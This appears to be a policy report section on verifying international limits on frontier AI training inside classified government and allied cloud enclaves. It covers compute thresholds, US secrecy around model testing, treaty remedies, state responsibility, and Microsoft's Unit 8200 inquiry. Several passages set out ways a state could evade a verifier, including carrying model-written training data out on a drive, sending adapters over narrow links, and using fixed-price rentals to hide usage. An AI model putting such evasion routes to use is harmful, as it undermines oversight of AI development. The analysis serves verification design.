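The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, would make some of these figures public. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), sites with a demand of 25 megawatts or more would report their electricity use every year, whether or not they ran AI. Annual totals would be too coarse to reveal the run just described. A building slightly below that threshold could also hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents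 and reach $10^{26}$ operations in 116 days without reporting anything. Congress would have to decide whether the law covered classified buildings.

Staff movements are easy to follow from job advertisements and professional profiles, but they may soon become weaker evidence of classified training. If the NSA required clearances for research on cryptography, some frontier researchers would apply for them despite having no involvement in a classified training run.

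Several weak signs may look more convincing together than they should. Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a hidden run in a given enclave at 2%, and each of the first three signs appears 80% of the time if there is a run and 30% of the time if there is not. If the signs were independent, seeing all three would raise the chance to 28%. But an agency that was only expanding would buy chips, use more power and give more engineers security clearances at the same time. If a single expansion accounts for all three signs, together they are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance rises only to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate is a reason not to accuse a state on the basis of growth alone.

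A commercial model with no declared run has different innocent explanations from the other signs, so it adds more evidence. It is also the only one of the four signs that a verifier can follow up entirely outside the enclave, by asking the developer for the training records. A model that seems too good for its declared run is much weaker evidence, because better algorithms could also explain it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and a verifier relying on older rules of thumb would have wrongly suspected hidden computing.

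### Secrecy that needs no classified computer

In 2026 the US government kept much information about frontier AI secret while the chips stayed in commercial data centres. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing, letting developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. On August 3 the White House said it had completed the framework for this testing but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

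The next day officials discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The officials told the firms they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the talks would not volunteer for tests they knew too little about. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

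The government's role seems to go beyond voluntary testing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking". A Semafor columnist points out that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, though he suspects that the government hasn't yet worked out much to hide.

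A verifier could still see a training run in a monitored hall, but it would not learn what the resulting model could do, because the test results would belong to the NSA. If compute thresholds keep getting less reliable, as Kaplan's figures suggest, an agreement will need those results more than any other evidence.

Warner's Secure AI Act, from the same July package, would make the testing compulsory. Developers of models that pose serious national security risks would have to give the NSA access to the models, including the weights and the software to run them, at least 21 days before release. Developers that fail to comply could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block a release. King & Spalding considers the package unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

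The bill's one clear benefit for a verifier is a public registry of frontier models, which the verifier could match against declared training runs. The bill would also give an intelligence agency a working copy of every covered model, so a treaty would need to bar the agency from training those copies further. Because the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, a model that a developer kept for its own use would apparently not be covered by either the testing or the registry.

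The cryptography dispute shows how long such secrecy can last. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates. According to VandeHei, the developers and the administration had been in private discussions since the summer. The Secret building could have finished a $10^{26}$-operation run in that time. The comparison is not reassuring, even though a training run would probably be harder to keep quiet because it would involve more people and equipment than a mathematical finding.

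Accounts of the NSA's request to pause the research differ. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's has been stopped since November, and that OpenAI has also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. Well-connected reporters could not establish whether the three companies had stopped the research, and a foreign verifier would find it even harder, because this kind of work can continue on chips a company is already using for something else.

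The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography research and to demand a first look at significant results. The Jerusalem Post could not say how the agency would enforce these requirements or whether they would be formal rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and Wheatley adds that foreign developers would carry on anyway. If the NSA goes ahead, cleared researchers may find it simplest to work in cleared buildings. There would then be a lawful reason for some frontier research to move into facilities covered by the exemption.

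Developers may also decide not to release their best models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

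If developers did stop releasing models, verifiers would lose the most useful sign in the table, a commercial model appearing without an observed training run. They would have to look for results produced by unreleased models instead. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the public learned what the model could do before having access to it. An agreement should require developers to declare internal models on the same terms as products.

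### A cap, an exit rule or a ban

Drafters have three main remedies against migration, and each deals with a different part of it.

| Remedy | Effect on a new $10^{26}$ run in the enclave | Effect on the Pentagon's fine-tuning plan | What the verifier checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents | Takes a year | None | Chip ledger and power supply | Finishing a run that began outside |
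| Declaration of models that leave | None | None | Training records of commercial models | Models that never leave |
| Ban on training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Software and cables inside | Very hard to see from outside |

A cap needs the least access, but it has to cover the country's total as well as each site. Otherwise five agencies could each have 8,000 chips. A cap also works poorly against a run that starts in a commercial hall and then moves to a classified site. With 8,000 chips, the last $10^{25}$ operations would take 36 days instead of seven, which would give inspectors a better chance of detecting the run but would not prevent it from finishing. Large government machines such as El Capitan would need an exception.

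The exit rule would require a developer to declare any model, or any training text written by a model, that leaves an enclave. Its strength is that a verifier can enforce it on the commercial side. Every frontier model on sale would have to match a monitored training run, and a model with no matching run would count as a violation wherever it came from. An agency would lose little, because a model that has learned the agency's secrets is not supposed to leave the enclave.

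Model-written text is the most likely way around the exit rule. A hidden model could write 100 billion tokens of worked answers, about 400 gigabytes, and a courier could carry them out on a pocket drive. The developer would then train a commercial model on them in full view of the verifier. To catch this, the verifier would have to check where the training data came from as well as how much computing the run used. No check could detect methods that engineers had memorized and used outside the facility.

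A complete ban on training would be the clearest rule, but it would forbid work that the Pentagon is planning and Microsoft already sells. Small violations would also be constant, since the whole Secret building could fine-tune a model on 10 billion tokens in only six minutes. A ban on large training runs is more realistic, and the cable limit would help enforce it while allowing small fine-tuning jobs.

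Reinforcement learning could weaken this arrangement, because hundreds of groups could each generate attempts and send them as text to one group that adjusts the weights. Sending a full 1-terabyte model back over a 1-megabit link would take 93 days, which rules out frequent updates. But engineers can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model, and a 1-gigabyte adapter would cross the same link in a little over two hours. It is uncertain how much ability adapters can add at this scale.

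A daily data allowance would close most of that gap. If the Secret building handled the volume of text assumed for GenAI.mil, each group would need about 9 megabytes a day. An allowance of 100 megabytes would easily cover analysts' questions, while a 1-gigabyte adapter would take ten days to transfer. Agencies that analyse drone footage would need far more, so they would have to keep that work in separately declared groups.

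The exit rule should come first, because it needs no access to any enclave and removes most of a company's reason to cheat. It would not affect a government that trains a model for its own use and keeps it inside the enclave. In that case, a verifier would have to rely on the cap, the cable limit and inspectors who could get close enough to check both.

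## Deciding who answers for allied agencies on American clouds

Governments other than the American one may also train models for their own use and keep them in enclaves. Amazon and Google also run or supply secret clouds for Australia, Israel, Germany and NATO, and reportedly for Britain's intelligence agencies. The machines may stand in one country, belong to a company from another, and hold secrets shared by a third. An agreement therefore has to settle which state must declare the site and admit inspectors, and which state has broken its promise if a forbidden training run takes place there.

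### Five foreign customers

Australia has published the most about its plans. In July 2024 the Australian Government said it would spend at least A$2 billion over ten years on a Top Secret cloud, which Amazon would build in partnership with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency. The government called the cloud "sovereign" and promised "greater interoperability" with the United States. Greene (2024), in *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence*, reported that the cloud would have three data centres at secret locations and start operating by 2027.

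The British deal is known only from the press. GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of ASD, reportedly signed it in 2021 for itself, MI5 and MI6. Silicon UK puts its value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years and adds that the agencies never meant to publish the details. The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* cites people who knew the terms as saying Amazon would have no access to the data. *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raised the question of how anyone would oversee a contractor based abroad.

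Israel chose Amazon and Google in April 2021 for Nimbus, a $1.2 billion project to provide cloud services to its public sector and military (Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*). Globes' *AWS to open Israel regional datacenter in 2023* gives the term as seven years, so the contract should run until about 2028. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* described a Guardian investigation into photographs that the army reportedly sent to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv for facial recognition.

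NATO and Germany are buying Google's air-gapped product, which runs on the customer's premises. Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract with NATO's communications agency in November 2025 and expected to install the system within months. It will serve a training and analysis centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Breaking Defense describes the centre as a partnership for learning from Russia's war against Ukraine. The German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) ordered two separate installations in 2025 through BWI, a federally owned company that runs their IT. These are due to start operating at the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*.

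| Customer | Where the machines stand | Who runs them | Whose secrets they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Three secret sites in Australia | A local Amazon subsidiary | Ten intelligence agencies and the Defence department |
| Britain | Britain, according to press reports | Amazon, reportedly without access to the data | GCHQ, MI5 and MI6; the Ministry of Defence in joint operations |
| Israel (Nimbus) | Israel, but most AI work still ran abroad in 2025 | Amazon and Google | Government ministries and the military |
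| NATO | On the territory of a NATO member | NATO's agency controls the data; staffing is not public | NATO, and perhaps Ukraine |
| Germany | The Bundeswehr's own data centres | BWI | The Bundeswehr |

The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* lists the Australian users, and heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* describes the German arrangements. Public accounts are less clear about who owns the servers. Amazon is building the Australian cloud and probably owns its hardware. Germany seems to be buying its own servers, though a framework agreement like BWI's could also cover rented equipment.

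The German deal has drawn criticism at home for making the army dependent on Google. In heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, a Google executive replies that the system is completely sealed off, like a "Fort Knox" for data. If so, Google would be unable to detect a forbidden training run on it.

### Jurisdiction or control

Arms control treaties usually tie a state's duties to places. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must declare the chemical weapons it owns and any others in a place under its "jurisdiction or control". Jurisdiction is the legal power to make and enforce rules, which a state has throughout its own territory. Control depends on the facts and can extend to places a state runs abroad, such as occupied land or a military base. Two states can therefore have duties at the same site. The convention allows for this by requiring a party to report another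 state's chemical weapons on its territory, even in a place the other state controls.

These words are hard to apply to cloud companies. An American parent company controls its Australian subsidiary under company law, but that does not give the American government control of the subsidiary's building. The American government can regulate the parent, though, and its export rules already govern what happens to American chips abroad. A lawyer could use these facts to argue for or against an American duty, so the drafters should define both words instead of copying them.

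General international law determines which state is responsible for a breach. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as existing law. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of that state, even if the organ disobeyed its instructions (Article 7). This plainly covers intelligence agencies.

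Under Article 8, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has read "control" to mean effective control of the particular operation, so licensing a company or being its largest customer would not be enough.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a breach is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be a breach if the helper committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend its aid to make the breach easier. The condition that the act would also be a breach by the helper matters most here, because it excuses any state that has not joined the agreement.

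### An Australian agency breaks the limit

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above $10^{25}$ operations in exempt enclaves. ASD uses 10,000 H100-equivalents in its Top Secret cloud for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (5.2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

Amazon's Australian subsidiary owns the machines, and its staff keep them running throughout. This case is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that ASD plans such a run. But AI is one of the cloud's announced purposes, and Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that Anthropic has worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023.

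| Question | Only Australia is a party | Only the United States is a party |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the site? | Australia | Possibly nobody |
| Who admits inspectors? | Australia | Nobody has to |
| Who is in breach? | Australia | Probably nobody |

When Australia is the party to the agreement, it is clearly responsible for the run under ordinary rules, because ASD is an Australian state organ. The building is on Australian territory, so Parliament can require the subsidiary to allow inspections. Even if American officials knew about the run and approved the chip exports that made it possible, Article 16 would not make the United States responsible, because the United States never promised to refrain from such runs itself. Amazon is not in breach of the agreement either, since treaties bind states, but Australian law could still punish the subsidiary.

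If only the United States has joined, the same run may not violate anything. Australia made no promise, so no one can be assisting an Australian breach. Amazon's employees supplied power and replaced broken chips for an Australian customer, but that work does not count as American conduct unless the American government directed it. The United States could ask Australia to admit inspectors but could not require it to.

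That would be a serious gap, because a party could comply fully while its companies hosted forbidden runs for its closest allies, and the allies could then share the finished models with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this with a broader promise not to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", including a state that never joined, to do what the convention forbids. An AI agreement with the same wording would put the United States in breach if its officials approved a chip shipment in order to help ASD's run.

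A promise about officials would not cover a company that acted alone, so the agreement would also have to require each party to regulate its companies' foreign subsidiaries. The chemical convention requires parties to extend their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, but not to regulate their companies' foreign subsidiaries. The same rule here would cover an American engineer working in Australia but not a company registered there.

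Allies may ask for exceptions like the one Australia made for cluster munitions. Australia has joined the convention that bans these weapons, but the United States has not. The convention lets members take part in military operations with non-members, and Australia's 2012 law exempts visiting forces that keep the weapons at bases in Australia. A similar clause for AI would reopen the gap for the states that share the most intelligence with each other.

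If both countries were parties, Australia would be in breach and the United States might be too. If an American official knew of the run and sent chips to help it, Article 16 would apply, and neither state's responsibility would reduce the other's.

### What Microsoft could learn about Unit 8200

Making the United States answer for Amazon's foreign sites assumes that Amazon knows what happens there. The best public evidence on whether a cloud provider knows this is Microsoft's inquiry into Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit.

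In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in Israel's government cloud, which runs on other companies' services. On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, although it was unclear how much belonged to the unit.

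Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers read the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files. From these records, they found that the Israeli defence ministry had used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

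By then the unit had already moved the data out, in early August, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report that GeekWire cites. Over a link carrying 100 gigabits per second, copying all 11,500 terabytes would take about 11 days, while copying a 1-terabyte AI model would take 80 seconds. An agreement that relied on providers to investigate would need them to preserve usage records before the customer learned of any suspicion, and even then the model's weights would probably be gone.

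Headquarters may also have known less than the local office. The Decoder, citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used its systems. The subsidiary's head and several managers responsible for governance left in 2026. Microsoft does not mention the departures in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but it promises to review how it handles security clearances outside the United States. Clearances can require employees to keep a customer's secrets from their own managers, including any who would have to sign a declaration.

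Business records should be better evidence of a large training run than of surveillance, because somebody has to open a file to learn that it contains phone calls. ASD's 60-day run would use 14.4 million chip-hours, which would add $43 million to a metered bill at the illustrative price of $3 an hour. Amazon told The Guardian that it has no "visibility" into customers' workloads, but it still has to charge for them. An agency could avoid this increase in its bill by renting a whole hall at a fixed yearly price. Even a metered bill would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering an unusually large number of queries.

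Microsoft had unusual freedom when it enforced its rules. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* points out that the disputed data was outside Israel under a standard commercial contract, which made the service easy to end. Globes also relays Guardian findings that Nimbus bars Amazon and Google from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of use. Since Microsoft acted, Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud computing to those two companies.

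### Orders from Washington and secrecy laws abroad

Suppose the American government ordered Amazon to report on the run in Australia. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law written for criminal investigations, requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. A treaty declaration would need its own legal basis, but Congress could write one with the same reach.

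Australia's Intelligence Services Act makes it a crime for ASD's contractors, or their employees, to pass on information about the agency's work without permission. An American court could still order Amazon to disclose such information. In a 1987 case involving a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court said that foreign secrecy laws do not remove this power, although courts should weigh the other country's interests. Amazon's staff in Australia could then go to prison for complying with the order, while the parent company could face penalties if they refused. Amazon's best defence might be that its headquarters does not possess or control anything held in an air-gapped data hall run by security-cleared Australians.

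Some host states may have prepared for such orders. According to the leaked documents that Globes describes, Amazon and Google agreed to warn Israel with coded payments whenever they gave its data to a foreign government under a gag order. The amount was based on the requesting country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States and 3,530 meant Ireland. If the companies could not lawfully reveal the country, they were to pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. Israel's Finance Ministry called the claims baseless, and Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. If the reports are accurate, Israel would soon have learned of a secret American request about a Nimbus site.

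A provider should not have to break one country's criminal law to obey another's. It would be better for one government to send its questions to the other, which would then instruct the company. Both countries would have to change their secrecy laws so that the company could release a short list of facts, such as chip types, serial numbers and monthly power use. Israel's reported demands suggest that a state would accept this only if it saw every request.

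### When a partner can veto disclosure

A host country willing to allow inspections may still have promised other states that it will keep their secrets. Intelligence agencies follow a "third party rule", under which an agency that receives information from a partner may not pass it on without the partner's consent. The 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers, which Australia, Canada and New Zealand later joined, included this rule. An Australian cloud designed to work closely with the United States will almost certainly hold American intelligence, so the United States could object to an inspection.

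Courts have occasionally overridden the rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal rejected the British government's objections and published seven paragraphs about American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. An American court had already disclosed much of the substance. Parliament responded in 2013 by limiting the courts' power to order such disclosures, so a verifier should not expect judges to solve this problem.

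The veto would cause the most trouble if Australia had joined the agreement and the United States had not, because a non-member could then block inspections in a member's territory. Australia would remain responsible, since a promise to one state does not release it from a promise to another, but inspectors would still be unable to enter.

Australia should therefore get written consent to fixed inspection terms from every partner whose intelligence would go in a hall, before it declares the hall exempt and before the intelligence arrives. The terms could match those of the managed access visit to the example campus. A partner that refused could keep its material in another building. Australia would certify that it had all the consents without listing the partners, since the list would be sensitive. If American officials objected to revealing the hall's size, Australia could declare an upper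 limit instead of an exact count.

### Who should make the declaration

| Who declares | In the Australian case | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Australia lists the building, its chips and Amazon's role | There is no declaration if the host has not joined |
| Operator's home state | The United States declares Amazon's site in Australia | It cannot enter the building or change Australian secrecy law |
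| Both states jointly | Each signs the same declaration | Either can hold it up, leaving the site undeclared |
| Provider | Amazon reports directly to the verifier | Its headquarters may not know, and its local staff may be breaking the law |

The host state is the best choice for the main declaration because only it has clear legal power over the building. The Unit 8200 case showed that a foreign agency can rent space in a commercial data centre without the local government knowing. If only the host state may designate exempt enclaves on its territory, an agency that does this gets no exemption. An Israeli unit that rented chips in the Netherlands without the Dutch government's knowledge, for example, would be monitored like any other customer. If Israel had joined the agreement, it would still answer for the unit's conduct.

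The operator's home state should report only the chips its companies have sent to each country. Suppose the United States reports 10,000 chips delivered to Australian government clouds and Australia declares 9,000. The verifier can then ask about the other 1,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention has importers and exporters of certain chemicals report their trade in much the same way. Their figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different methods of counting, so a mismatch would justify little more than a question. If Australia stayed outside the agreement, the American report would at least show that the chips existed. Australia might object to the report revealing even the approximate size of its cloud.

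Two separate reports avoid the delays of a joint declaration, but inspections abroad still need both governments' cooperation. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent. It covered American missiles at bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, though none of these countries was a party to it. The United States signed a separate agreement with the five countries, and they let Soviet inspectors in. The comparison is limited, however, because those governments wanted the missiles removed, whereas Australia wants to keep its cloud.

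Legal duties on the provider would be a useful supplement. National law could require Amazon to keep usage records for a fixed period, label every chip it installs in an exempt hall, and tell the host government when a customer's use passes a limit. These duties would cover Amazon's domestic operations and its foreign subsidiaries. Amazon would not have to judge an ally's intelligence work or report on it to foreigners.

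Germany would be the easiest of the five customers to fit into this scheme, since a German state company will manage the Bundeswehr's machines in the Bundeswehr's own buildings. NATO would be the hardest because it is not a state, it decides by consensus among 32 members, and its treaties protect its archives from search. Poland, or whichever member hosts the servers, could declare them but might have no right to open them. The host would need to get NATO's consent to inspection before the machines held any secrets, and Google planned to start installing them soon after November 2025. Australia and Germany have a little more time if their 2027 target still holds.
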